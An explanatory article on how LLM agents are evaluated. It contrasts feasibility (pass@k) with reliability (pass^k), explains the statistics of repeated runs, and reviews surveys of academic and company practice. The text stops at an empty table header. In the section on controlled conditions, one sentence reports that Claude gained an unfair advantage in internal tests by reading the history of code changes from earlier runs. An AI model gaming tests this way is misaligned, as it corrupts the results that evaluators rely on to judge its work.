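# Evaluating LLM agents: feasibility under controlled conditions and reliability in deployment

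## What does it mean that an agent can do a task, or does it reliably?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over several steps to complete a task. A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. With tools, it can write a request to look up a booking or run some code. Other software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to produce its next step. Companies use agents for customer service, programming and office work, and both companies and researchers test them to find out how far people can depend on their work.

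Most such tests use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading each. For earlier language models, a task was often a question, and grading meant comparing the answer with a key. Agent benchmarks are far more complex. *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) describes tasks that each come as a container, an isolated software environment that holds a whole project, and the model makes tens or hundreds of tool calls as it works through each task. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares testing a language model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to assessing the whole car under various driving conditions.

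An evaluation of an LLM agent can measure two different properties. Feasibility is whether the agent can complete a task at all, and reliability is how dependably it works correctly over time in a stated environment.

### One request, from message to grade

A hotel guest asks a travel company's support agent for a quiet room on an upcoming booking, but doesn't give the booking reference or explain what they mean by quiet. The example comes from Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, which describes a testing framework and its 507 business tasks. To finish the job, the agent has to ask for both details, find the booking, add "Quiet room away from elevators and ice machines" to its special requests, and close the support ticket with the correct resolution. It also has to tell the guest that the hotel cannot guarantee the room.

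The model reaches these records only through the harness, the software that gives the model its tools, passes on results and controls when the model stops (many papers call it a "scaffold"). When the model writes a call to the booking lookup, the harness forwards the call to the booking system and adds the returned record to the text the model works from. The model then produces another call or a message to the guest. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together, and that the same model may score better or worse in a different harness.

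A second language model plays the guest. Its private notes contain the booking reference and the room preference, which it supplies only when the agent asks. The records are synthetic too. Each run, meaning one attempt by an agent at one task, begins with an empty list of special requests and an open ticket. Microsoft's software starts new copies of the tool programs for each run, loads the same records into them and shuts them down at the end, so changes from one run cannot affect another.

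Two runs from that same start can differ in whether the agent changes the booking. In both, the agent asks for the reference and reads the booking. In the first, it then calls the tool that modifies the booking, closes the ticket, and replies that it has added the request, subject to availability. In the second, it sends the same reply without modifying the booking or closing the ticket. The guest may see no difference between the two conversations, but after the second, the list of special requests is still empty, which the guest will discover at check-in.

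Runs that start from the same conditions can differ because a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the software that runs it commonly picks among them partly by chance. Even a very likely step is therefore not certain. The simulated guest is also a language model, so its answers may be worded slightly differently in each run. Small differences can grow because each step builds on earlier ones. For example, an agent that opens the wrong booking will make its later changes to the wrong record. But many differences are harmless. One run may read the ticket first, skip the customer's profile or repeat a lookup after a temporary error, and still leave everything as it should be.

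The grader, which can be a program, a person or another model, decides whether a run passed, so it must tell the harmless differences from the harmful ones. For the quiet-room request, Microsoft relies mainly on final-state grading, which checks the records or files the agent leaves behind rather than what it says it did. A program computes a short fingerprint of the database after the run and compares it with the fingerprint of the correct database. The run with the empty list fails. Any run that ends with the correct records passes this check, whatever the order of its tool calls.

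The warning about availability isn't recorded in the database, and an agent can phrase it in many acceptable ways, so the test uses an LLM judge, a language model that answers one narrow yes-or-no question about the agent's reply. Grading programs are fast and give the same verdict every time, but they can reject a good answer in an unexpected form. LLM judges can handle free wording, but their verdicts can vary, so Anthropic advises checking them against human experts. Expert judgement is the usual standard, but it is slow and expensive to obtain.

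### What one success establishes

To say that an agent can do a task is to claim that at least one run with a particular model, harness and set of tools can complete it. One correctly graded success is enough to establish this, but failures are much less conclusive. After ten failed runs, the eleventh might still have passed, or the task itself might be faulty and impossible for anyone to pass. For current top models, Anthropic considers a task with no passes in a hundred runs more likely to be broken than beyond the agent's ability.

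Reliability is an older concept from engineering. Lyu, in *Chapter 1* of a handbook on software reliability, defines it as the probability that software operates without failure for a specified period in a specified environment. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, takes a very similar definition from an international standard and applies it to AI systems. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) shortens the idea to "consistent correct behavior over time". The engineering definition is the most useful of these because anyone who claims reliability under it must specify what counts as a failure, over what period, and in what environment.

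Lyu allows failure to be defined either as a result that doesn't meet the specification or as behavior that the user perceives as a breakdown of the expected service. In the bad quiet-room runs, the record is wrong immediately, but the guest notices nothing until arrival, perhaps weeks later. A benchmark with access to the records can count the failure right away, while a company that waits for complaints will count it late, or never if the guest puts up with the noise.

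Lyu allows the period to be measured in program runs or transactions instead of hours, which suits agents because they can fail only when in use. The length of the period still matters a great deal. Suppose an agent handles each request correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the others, and the hotel company receives 100 requests a day. The chance of a day without any failure is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the agent fails at least once on most days.

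Software engineers describe part of the environment with an operational profile, which lists the operations that the software performs and the probability of each. If an agent succeeds on 98% of room requests and 70% of refund requests, it succeeds on about 97% of requests overall when refunds make up 5% of the traffic, but on only 84% when they make up half. The agent is the same in both cases, so a reliability figure means rather little without a description of the mix of requests it covers.

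A single success provides almost no information about how reliably an agent can do a task. An agent that succeeds one time in ten under controlled conditions has a 10% chance of passing a single test, and if it passes, the result looks the same as that of an agent that never fails. At the customary 5% risk of error, one pass rules out only success rates below 5%. Ruling out rates below 99% takes 299 passes without a failure, on independent runs under the same conditions. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) also notes that a single successful run may reflect luck.

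A single correct output proves feasibility, so *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) goes too far in stating that it "proves nothing". For some uses, feasibility is most of what people need. A programmer who can check ten proposed fixes automatically and keep the one that works can use an agent that succeeds only occasionally. The hotel guest gets only one run and so needs a reliable agent. Two common scores reflect this distinction: pass@k measures whether an agent succeeds at least once in k runs, and pass^k measures whether it succeeds in all of them.

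*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries treat reliability, and divides it into four parts. Consistency means getting the same outcome when the agent repeats the same task. Robustness means maintaining performance when wording, tools or data change, for instance when the guest asks for "somewhere away from the lift". Predictability is how well the agent's expressed confidence indicates whether it will succeed, so that a person can step in when it is likely to fail. Safety is defined, deliberately narrowly, as how much harm a failure does. An accidental cancellation, which leaves the guest without a room, is worse than a missing room preference, which may lose them a night's sleep.

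Definitions of reliability differ. Mohammadi and colleagues include consistency and robustness but treat safety as a separate objective, and NIST also lists safety separately. An agent that never updates the booking is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this deliberately because they want to measure reliability apart from capability, and a limited agent that behaves dependably within its range can be more useful than a more capable but erratic one. In the engineering sense, however, operation without failure includes doing the task correctly, so an agent that is always wrong has no reliability on that task.

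### Controlled conditions and deployment

An evaluation is controlled when the evaluator fixes the tasks, tools, data and starting state. In deployment, real users use the agent for real work. The quiet-room test is a controlled evaluation, and the effort Microsoft puts into it provides several benefits that live use seldom offers.

Controlled conditions make tests more repeatable. Microsoft runs each task 20 times and starts every run from the same records, so leftovers from an earlier attempt cannot explain a different result. Anthropic found that its model Claude had gained an unfair advantage in some internal tests by examining the history of code changes from previous runs. A clean start removes much of the outside variation but not all of it, since the simulated guest may still answer differently.

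Fixed conditions also make comparison fair, because an evaluator can change the model while keeping the guest's request, the records and the tools the same. In live use, two agents never serve the same guest at the same moment. A company can instead run an A/B test, which randomly divides users between two versions and compares the averages, but this requires enough traffic and may take days or weeks.

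Whoever wrote the controlled task decided in advance what the booking and the ticket should contain at the end. A company monitoring live conversations sees a polite reply confirming the request, but can't grade it unless someone looks up the booking and works out what it should contain. Anthropic lists this lack of a known correct answer as a weakness of monitoring, though monitoring is also the way to see how an agent performs with actual users.

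Controlled tests leave out conditions that an agent meets in deployment. Real guests may ask to change three bookings in one message, give the wrong reference, or write while the booking system is down. Evaluators can reword requests or make tools fail on purpose to measure robustness under controlled conditions, but they can only include the problems they thought of. Anthropic warns that automated tests create false confidence when they do not match real usage, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes them as a common measurement tool that cannot meet every objective. NIST notes that organizations often assess the reliability of systems already in use through continued testing or monitoring.

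Feasibility and reliability can therefore each be tested in the laboratory or in live use. Running the quiet-room task twenty times under controlled conditions gives some evidence of consistency, while a first live trial may show only that the agent can do the job. The same task can also test feasibility at first and reliability later. Anthropic describes how a development team begins with tasks that its agent mostly fails, improves the agent until it passes nearly all of them, and then keeps rerunning them to catch any decline.

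The labels "academic" and "industrial" evaluation likewise describe tendencies. Academic studies have mostly measured feasibility on fixed tasks before deployment, and companies that run agents tend to care more about reliability in their own setting, but the two share people and methods. Mohammadi and colleagues work at the software company SAP and published their survey at an academic conference. Pan and colleagues, who study agents in live use, come from several universities, the bank Intesa Sanpaolo and IBM. Microsoft and another company, Toloka, built the task set behind the quiet-room example, and it has the fixed tasks and fresh starts of a university benchmark.

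## How is feasibility scored, and how is reliability?

An evaluator can score feasibility and reliability from the same test results. The agent attempts each task several times, the grader marks every run as a pass or a fail, and the evaluator counts the passes. Suppose that on a particular task the agent has a fixed probability p of succeeding in any one run. Three scores follow from p:

- pass@1 is the probability that a single run succeeds, which is p itself.
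- pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. All k runs fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.
- pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the probability that all k runs succeed, which is p^k.

Pass@k is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k runs of a task, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds in all k. A benchmark's score is the average of the chosen measure over its tasks. In an example from Anthropic, an agent that succeeds in 75% of runs has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three runs and about a 42% chance of succeeding in all three. The two measures are equal when k = 1. As k grows, pass@k never falls and pass^k never rises.

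Pass@k with a large k measures feasibility, since it is high whenever the agent has an appreciable chance of doing the task. Pass^k measures consistency, which is one part of reliability. Pass@1 is usually the main figure reported, though *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) points out that most papers compute it from only one run per task.

### Pass@k and code that tests can check

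Pass@k comes from research on automatic programming. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) described a system that translated pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in ordinary language, into C++. The system could try up to 100 versions of a program, compiling each one and running it on public tests. It submitted a version that passed, and the researchers checked that version against hidden tests. The success rate was 44.7% with 100 attempts, compared with about 25% for the system's first choice alone.

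Two years later, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used pass@k to measure OpenAI's programming model Codex. They wrote 164 small Python problems, each with several unit tests, which are short programs that check whether the code returns the right results. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. On one problem in the paper, a single attempt had a 0.5% chance of passing, and at that rate the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 39%.

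Those hundred attempts are useful only if there is a way to pick out a good one. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle, which already has the unit tests, choose the best of k attempts. They found that a version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt, and 77.5% when they used the unit tests to choose among 100. When they instead chose the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. Most of the gain from repeated attempts therefore depended on having the tests, which a programmer using autocomplete usually doesn't have.

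Optimizing for pass@k can also make single attempts worse. Chen and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next piece of text. One of their models had its highest pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and its highest pass@100 at 0.8. Attempts differ more from each other at higher temperatures, which helps pass@100 because only one attempt has to work.

Brooker (2026), in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, calls pass@k "exponentially forgiving". A twenty-sided die lands on a chosen number 5% of the time, but its pass@100, the chance of getting that number at least once in 100 rolls, is 99.4%. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues that people who try an agent ten times and get one good result will regard it as junk. He would keep pass@k for simple tasks with reliable automatic checks and no person in the loop. This is a fair objection to presenting pass@k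 as a measure of how often an agent works, but the score is still sound evidence of feasibility, because one success is enough to show that the agent can do the task.

### Pass^k and customers who each need a correct result

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer service. In this benchmark from the company Sierra, a language model plays shoppers and airline passengers who want to change orders and bookings, and grading is based mainly on the final state of the database. In customer service, nobody can choose the best of several attempts afterwards, because an agent that refunds the wrong item and then tries again may have issued two refunds.

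Pass^k counts a success only if all k runs of the same task are correct, as if k customers had brought the same request and each needed a correct result. The best agent that Yao and colleagues tested scored much lower on pass^k than on single runs.

### Estimating the scores from a limited number of runs

The evaluator has to estimate p from n runs of a task, of which c succeeded. The estimate for pass@1 is c/n. To estimate pass@k for values of k up to 100, Chen and colleagues made 200 runs per problem and used all of them. They found that making only k runs and checking whether any succeeded gave very noisy results.

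The method is to consider every possible group of k runs out of the n. There are C(n, k) such groups, where C(n, k), read "n choose k", is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A group contains only failures if all its members come from the n − c failed runs, and there are C(n−c, k) groups of that kind. Similarly, C(c, k) groups contain only successes. The estimates for one task are therefore:

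pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

When there are fewer than k failures, C(n−c, k) is zero, so the pass@k estimate is 100%. When there are fewer than k successes, the pass^k estimate is zero.

If an agent succeeds in three of five runs and k is 2, the runs form ten pairs. Three pairs contain two successes, six contain one success and one failure, and one contains two failures. The estimate of pass^2, which counts pairs where both runs succeed, is 3/10, or 30%. The estimate of pass@2, which counts pairs with at least one success, is 9/10, or 90%.

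These estimates are unbiased, meaning they average out to the true value over many repetitions of the whole test. Each group consists of k separate runs, so the probability that all of them succeed is exactly p^k. Averaging over all the groups doesn't change that expected value, even though the groups overlap.

A simpler method is to put the observed success rate into the formula, which for three successes in five gives 0.6^2, or 36%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that this estimate of pass^k is too high on average because it amounts to drawing runs with replacement. The same run can then appear twice in a pair, and its two results always match. For an agent that truly succeeds 60% of the time, the simple method applied to 20 runs gives an average pass^5 of 10.4%, while the true value is 7.8%. The simple method makes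 pass@k too low for the same reason.

Some researchers use the simple method anyway. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), the paper on Microsoft's ThinkingBox benchmark, reports the simple estimate because the unbiased one is zero whenever a task has fewer than k successes. With 20 runs and k = 20, a task the agent passed 19 times scores zero by the unbiased formula and 36% by the simple one. Readers can't safely compare pass^k figures from two papers without checking which formula each used.

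### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks. Agent A always solves the same six and never solves the other four. Agent B has a 60% chance of solving each task in every run.

| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Agent B | 60% | 99% | 8% |

For agent B, pass@5 is 1 − 0.4^5, or about 99%, and pass^5 is 0.6^5, or about 8%. Agent A scores 60% on both metrics for every k, because it either always passes or always fails a given task. Anthropic's statement that pass@k approaches 100% and pass^k falls to 0% by k = 10 applies to agents like B but not to those like A.

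The example also shows why the evaluator must compute the score for each task before averaging. Raising the overall 60% to the fifth power gives a pass^5 of 8% for both agents, which is 52 percentage points too low for A.

Agent A suits a company that can sort its requests. After testing shows which six tasks A can do, the company can give it those and send the other four to staff. This doesn't work with Agent B, which has a 40% chance of giving a wrong result on any of the ten. But B is the better choice for a programmer who can check each attempt with good unit tests. Five attempts will almost always include one that works, and the first success takes fewer than two attempts on average, whereas A will keep failing at the four tasks it can't do.

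The average alone hides this difference, as Rabanser and colleagues also point out. They add that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant to a person who reviews its output, but unacceptable when it acts alone.

An agent with a high pass^k can still do poorly on a varied stream of requests. If five customers each bring one of the ten tasks at random, either agent has a 0.6^5, or 8%, chance of giving all five a correct result. Agent A's 60% applies when all five bring the same request.

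Real agents fall between A and B. Bjarnason and colleagues ran several agents ten times on 500 programming tasks. One agent, built on the model Devstral-2, had a pass@1 of 63.5%, close to the figure in the example. Its pass@5 was 76.2% and its pass^5 was 49.1%, so it was much more like A. Another, built on DeepSWE-preview, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass@5 would have been about 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%.

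Comparing the scores can also show what kind of improvement a developer has made. Milletarì and Kundu tested Qwen-3.8-27b on ThinkingBox's business tasks before and after further training. Pass@1 rose by between 4 and 15 percentage points in all five business areas. The difference in pass@k was no longer statistically clear at k = 5 and had almost vanished at k = 20, while the estimates of pass^k rose. The training mainly made the agent more consistent on tasks it could already do sometimes, and it learned to do few new ones.

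### What pass^k leaves out

Pass^k depends on both consistency and ability. Agent A behaves identically every time, but its pass^5 is only 60% because it consistently fails four tasks. Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency separately as (2p − 1)^2, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. This is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Averaged over the ten tasks, it is 1 for agent A and 0.04 for agent B.

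Repeating a task under fixed conditions also shows little about robustness. In τ-bench, the simulated customer's instructions and the database's behavior are the same in every run, and only the messages from the two language models vary. Repeated runs therefore test whether the agent can handle differently worded conversations about the same request, but not whether it can handle a tool that stops responding or a database that starts returning dates in another format.

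Rabanser and colleagues measured robustness by rewording each task in five ways, making tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changing the names and formats that the tools used. They divided the success rate under each kind of change by the ordinary success rate, so an agent that drops from 60% to 45% when tools fail scores 0.75 for robustness to tool failures.

The pass^k metric counts every failure equally, however much harm it does. Rabanser and colleagues used an LLM judge to find runs in which an agent broke a rule, such as changing an account without checking the customer's identity. They weighted each violation 0.25, 0.5 or 1 by severity. They left the resulting safety score out of their overall reliability score because a good average could hide a rare catastrophe.

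pass^k also doesn't depend on whether the agent can recognize its own failures. Suppose that agent B reports 60% confidence after every run. This matches its actual success rate, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone decide which results to check. If B instead reported high confidence after its successes and low confidence after its failures, a company could use it quite safely by having staff review the low-confidence results, even though its pass^5 would still be 8%.

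### What a series of successes can prove

In the example, agent A always solves six of the tasks. Testing cannot prove that an agent always solves a task, because an evaluator sees only a limited number of successes.

An agent with a true failure rate of f passes 20 runs out of 20 with probability (1 − f)^20. That probability is just under 5% when f is 14%, so 20 passes out of 20 rule out failure rates above about 14% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, and five passes out of five are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%.

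The usual formula for the uncertainty of a success rate doesn't work when the observed rate is 100%. As Milletarì and Kundu note, it gives an error of zero, as if the evaluator had proved that the agent never fails.

If a large number of runs, n, all succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and apply it to drug trials in which no patient suffered a particular side effect. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, or about 4,700 with one failure. A hotel company with 100 requests a day handles 3,000 in a month. At that volume, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1% would still make a mistake about every ten days.

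*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for side effects before drawing conclusions from a report of none. The same caution applies to evaluating agents, because a grader that checks only the booking records will pass a run in which the agent wrongly told a guest that a quiet room was guaranteed.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the formulas for pass@k and pass^k are valid when earlier attempts leave the external state unchanged for later ones, which is one reason to start each run from fresh records. Even when runs don't affect each other, the same conditions can influence all their results. Twenty runs on an afternoon when the booking system is working perfectly all benefit from that, so they provide less evidence than twenty runs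 spread over a month.

The evaluator must also run the agent under the conditions in which people will use it. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. To bound failures across all the hotel company's traffic, the evaluator would have to pick a new request at random from that traffic for each run, and start again whenever the company changed the model or its tools.

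## What do academic studies and companies each measure?

Reviews of published papers and tools cover academic evaluation of agents fairly well but miss much of what companies do, because companies keep a lot of their testing private. Surveys and interviews with people who build and run agents cover company practices, but only a few dozen people have answered the most relevant questions.

### When evaluation takes place

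*Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reviews 134 academic sources and 27 from outside academia, and records when each evaluation takes place and how it works.

| | Academic sources (134) | Other sources (27) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation only before deployment | 93% | 44% |
| Evaluation only after deployment | 2% | 15% |
| Continuous evaluation | 4% | 41% |
| Predefined test cases only | 98% | 81% |
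| Automated grading only | 88% | 44% |
| Results used to improve the agent | 29% | 81% |

The contrast in timing is large, but the 27 non-academic sources are tools, frameworks and platforms for evaluating agents, so they show what software is available rather than what companies do. The researchers searched for them on Google and judged them partly on their popularity and how often their developers updated them. A monitoring platform counts as continuous evaluation even if most of its customers only run tests before a release, and a company whose staff read transcripts every week isn't included.

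The table also shows that continuous evaluation does not always mean grading live work. Of the 27 tools, 22 use only predefined test cases and 11 evaluate continuously, so at least six do both. A hotel company with such a tool could rerun the quiet-room task every night without learning how the agent handled that day's guests.

Xia and colleagues did their main search in June 2024, for work published since 2022, and later added some newer sources they considered important. Their review therefore covers little of the research published after the main search, which includes most of the work that uses pass^k. The search terms also matched studies of language models in general.

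Xia and colleagues report that 89 of the academic sources rely mainly on overall scores such as accuracy or success rate, 29 examine intermediate steps, and 16 combine the two. They give the same three numbers for how many studies evaluate the model, the whole system or both. Two different classifications are unlikely to produce identical counts, so one set may be a copying error.

### Which properties papers report

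Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025), in *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, looked at what papers measure. They screened 138 papers and kept 84, published between January 2023 and April 2025. For each one they noted whether it reported at least one metric in each of four categories:

- 83% reported a technical metric, such as success rate or speed.
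- 53% reported a safety or governance metric, such as failure rates or compliance with regulations.
- 30% reported a human-centered metric, such as trust or ease of use.
- 30% reported an economic metric, such as cost savings.

For the hotel company, the pass rate on the quiet-room task would be a technical metric. Whether support staff trust the agent enough to use it is a human-centered question, and the cost of handling each request is an economic one.

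Only 15% of the papers had both technical and human-centered metrics, so about half of the papers with human-centered metrics had no technical ones. A paper needed only one metric of either type to be counted under that type. Ratings from a language model imitating a user counted as human-centered, so fewer than 30% of the papers may have involved actual people.

None of the categories isolates reliability. A paper counts as technical whether it reports pass^5 or one run per task, so the number of papers that measured consistency can't be inferred from the 83%. The closest figure is the 5% of papers, or about four, that measured anything over a longer period. This figure is more relevant here than the much-quoted 83% because reliability concerns operation over time.

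Jafari Meimandi and colleagues also compare academic and industry papers, but their percentages are inconsistent. They report technical metrics in 96% of academic papers and 87% of industry papers, yet in only 83% of papers overall. For human-centered metrics, they report 34% and 57%, but 30% overall. If the two groups together make up the 84 papers, the overall share has to lie between the two groups' shares, so the percentages are not safe to use. The direction of the differences may still be right, since it agrees with the common view that industry publications focus more on users and costs. The researchers also warn that their sample may not represent industry practice, because companies' evaluation methods are often proprietary.

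### How companies check agents in use

Pan and colleagues asked companies directly, interviewing 20 teams between April and November 2025 and running an online survey from July to October. The survey drew 306 responses, and the main results use the 86 that described an agent in full use or in a pilot with a limited group of users.

Of the 20 interviewed teams, 15 had no benchmark and used A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring of the live system instead. The other five had built their own benchmarks. One team created its tasks from scratch with experts in the field, while four reused material such as old test cases, system logs and support tickets. The five teams then extended their benchmarks in similar ways, by collecting users' questions and reactions and having experts examine the answers. Only one of the five also used public benchmarks, and only early in development.

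Seven of the 20 teams ran an LLM judge alongside the live agent. The judge scores each final response, and the system automatically accepts those above a chosen threshold. The rest go to an expert. Experts also check a fixed share of the accepted responses, for example 5%, in case the judge gave a bad response a high score.

Suppose the hotel company receives 100 requests a day and its judge accepts 80 of the responses. Staff would then read the other 20 and about four of the accepted ones. By the rule of three, they would have to check about 300 accepted responses and find no errors to rule out an error rate above 1% among them. At four a day, that would take about 75 days.

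The survey found a similar mix of human and automated evaluation. Human review was the most common method, at 74%, followed by model-based checks at 52%, rule-based checks at 42%, and comparison with outside sources or reference data at 39%. Only 31 people answered this question, so even if they were a random sample of everyone who runs agents, the true share using human review could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%.

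The question was which methods, "currently integrated into your system", gave people confidence that the agent consistently produced high-quality output. A nurse who approves every insurance decision therefore counts the same as an expert who tested the agent once before launch. The model-based group includes LLM judges and other techniques, such as generating several answers and checking whether they agree.

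Pan and colleagues' data are good evidence that automated grading usually supplements human judgement in these companies. About 39% of respondents used both human review and model-based checks, and in the interviews, every team with an LLM judge also had people reviewing the agent's work. Pan and colleagues go further than their data when they write in their abstract that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", because respondents could select as many methods as they liked and weren't asked which was the main one.

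### The agent alone, or the agent with a person

Pan and colleagues also asked how many steps an agent can take before it needs user input. Of the 60 people who answered, 47% said four or fewer and 22% said five to ten, which totals 68% after rounding. Another 17% said tens of steps, and 7% said there was no limit. The numbers were higher when the survey results included prototypes and research systems.

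These figures describe how long an agent works without help, and a complete task may involve several such stretches. On many benchmark tasks, nobody corrects the agent, so the score reflects only the agent's work. Companies, however, often see the combined results of an agent and a person. If a hotel employee approves every change to a booking, the company may have very few wrong bookings even though the agent often proposes wrong changes.

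Companies also limit what their agents are allowed to do. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the agent followed a largely predefined sequence of steps. One agent used in insurance always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. Six teams let their agents read information but not change it. Good results under these restrictions may not carry over to the same model with more freedom.

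None of the 20 teams reported using standard reliability measures for live software, such as "five nines" (99.999% availability, or about five minutes of downtime a year). They focused on whether the agent's output was correct and of good quality. That is sensible, because an agent can be available all year and still fail to change bookings when asked.

Only 39% of respondents had compared their agent with existing software, conventional methods or people doing the same work. A further 26% said there was nothing meaningful to compare it with, and the remaining 35% had not made a comparison.

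All these results come from survey respondents whom Pan and colleagues recruited at events about AI agents and through LinkedIn, Discord and X, and from interviewees they found through their own professional networks and similar events. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as an agent. Every question about results was optional, and the question about evaluation methods came after respondents were asked whether they wished to continue to an additional part of the survey.

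The focus on deployed agents also leaves out companies that tried an agent and gave it up, and projects that never reached deployment. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this favors successful projects and experienced developers. Fifteen of the 20 interview cases came from mature or late-stage organizations. Interviewees named models including Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, so the limits on steps reflect the agents of 2025 and may have risen since.

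### Informal testing in smaller teams

Two studies published in 2026 include more small companies. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people between February and May 2025. All of them build products with language models, though not all of the products are agents. Seventeen interviewees collected feedback from users, 15 worked with experts, 13 used automated tests, and 12 did "vibe checks", informally trying out the product to see whether its output seems right.

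Vibe checks can be methodical. One designer of a creative writing assistant gave the same kind of prompt to different fictional characters, read the replies aloud and recorded a mark for each in a spreadsheet. The marks were still one person's opinion, and another designer might have scored the replies differently. Such checks are mainly useful for finding obvious problems quickly.

User feedback has a different weakness, which is that it may not show how a product failed or whether it failed at all. An interviewee who worked on legal research explained that a thumbs-down doesn't show which of many possible errors occurred. Another described tests in which the product did something only roughly related to the user's request. The engineers considered this a bug, but the user was delighted. The product had failed under one of Lyu's two definitions, because it didn't meet its specification,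 but not under the other, because the user didn't perceive a failure.

Several teams consulted public leaderboards when choosing a model, but none evaluated its finished product with comprehensive general-purpose benchmarks, which one interviewee called "bordering on useless" for that purpose. Only three interviewees actively used LLM judges, a much smaller proportion than the 52% reported for model-based checks in the survey of deployed agents. The two studies' samples and categories differ too much to show whether the use of judges grew during 2025.

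The study's title refers to a further difficulty, knowing what to change. Teams often had evidence that a product performed badly but couldn't tell whether the fault lay in the instructions, the document retrieval or the model. An overall pass rate, whether from a benchmark or from customers, doesn't show which part of a product is at fault either.

*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 companies with AI products in December 2025 and January 2026. All belonged to one startup accelerator, which had invited 50 companies to take part. In 70% of the companies, developers did the testing as a side task, and 26% had no explicit evaluation criteria. Only 22% had a system that fed the results of A/B tests back into development. When a new version of a model came out, 63% had little confidence that they could tell whether it improved their product.

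Startups of this kind are a narrow sample, but larger organizations have reported similar habits. Van der Maden and colleagues cite an earlier study of teams at Microsoft, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, in which manual testing took up 77% of the effort and only 36% of teams had proper evaluation mechanisms. People do much of the evaluation in all these samples, so that finding is more dependable than any single percentage.

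Interviews can miss some of what a company does, even with a larger sample. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), based on interviews with 16 people from 12 companies, cautions that their accounts may not cover everything their organizations do, especially in large companies where practice varies between units. An engineer who says there is no benchmark may not know about one in another department.

### Why a company may have no benchmark

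The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed gave practical reasons for not using benchmarks. Regulated fields such as insurance underwriting have little public data to build one from, so a company has to write the tasks itself with help from experts and intended users. One team took months to create its first 40 or so scenarios, each with an environment, a problem and a solution, and another six months to reach about 100.

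Customization makes benchmarks harder to reuse. A company that sells voice agents could easily test the basic features, but most of its engineering effort went into adapting the agent to each client's tools, products and style of conversation. A benchmark built for one client might be of little use in judging how the agent would perform for another, and creating one for every client was impractical. A company supplying the quiet-room agent to 50 hotel chains with 50 booking systems would face a similar problem.

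In some jobs, the correct answer becomes known only much later. A programmer can compile and test an agent's code within minutes, but an insurer may discover a bad decision only through a financial loss or a delay in a patient's treatment, perhaps months afterwards. Such events are difficult to turn into an automatic grade.

Even teams that already had tests for older software couldn't always use them for agents. Three teams tried to add agents to the automatic checks that run whenever a developer changes the code, but they had not found a good way to adapt the checks. These checks normally expect the same input to produce the same result, and an agent can respond differently each time.

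Despite these obstacles, benchmarks can be based on company work. Lu and colleagues worked with seven companies to turn the companies' requirements into 94 fixed tasks. In one task, an agent reads 24 candidates' résumés and picks six for interview, and a program compares its picks with the correct shortlist. To pass, the agent needs an F1 score of at least 0.6. F1 combines the share of the agent's picks that are correct with the share of the correct candidates that it picked. If the correct shortlist also has six people, the agent needs to pick at least four of them.

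This task comes from a real company, but the test is still controlled because Lu and colleagues fixed the résumés, the instructions and the right answer. In practice, a recruiter may change the criteria after meeting the first candidates. Lu and colleagues also tested complete commercial products, as a company would when deciding what to buy. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64 out of 100 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 53 in OpenAI's Codex, so a company that compared only models would miss an 11-point difference between products.

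### Typical practice compared

The table below shows common practice, though many evaluations combine features from both columns. Why the practices differ, and how far the figures companies publish can be trusted, are separate questions.

| | Typical academic study | Typical company practice |
|---|---|---|
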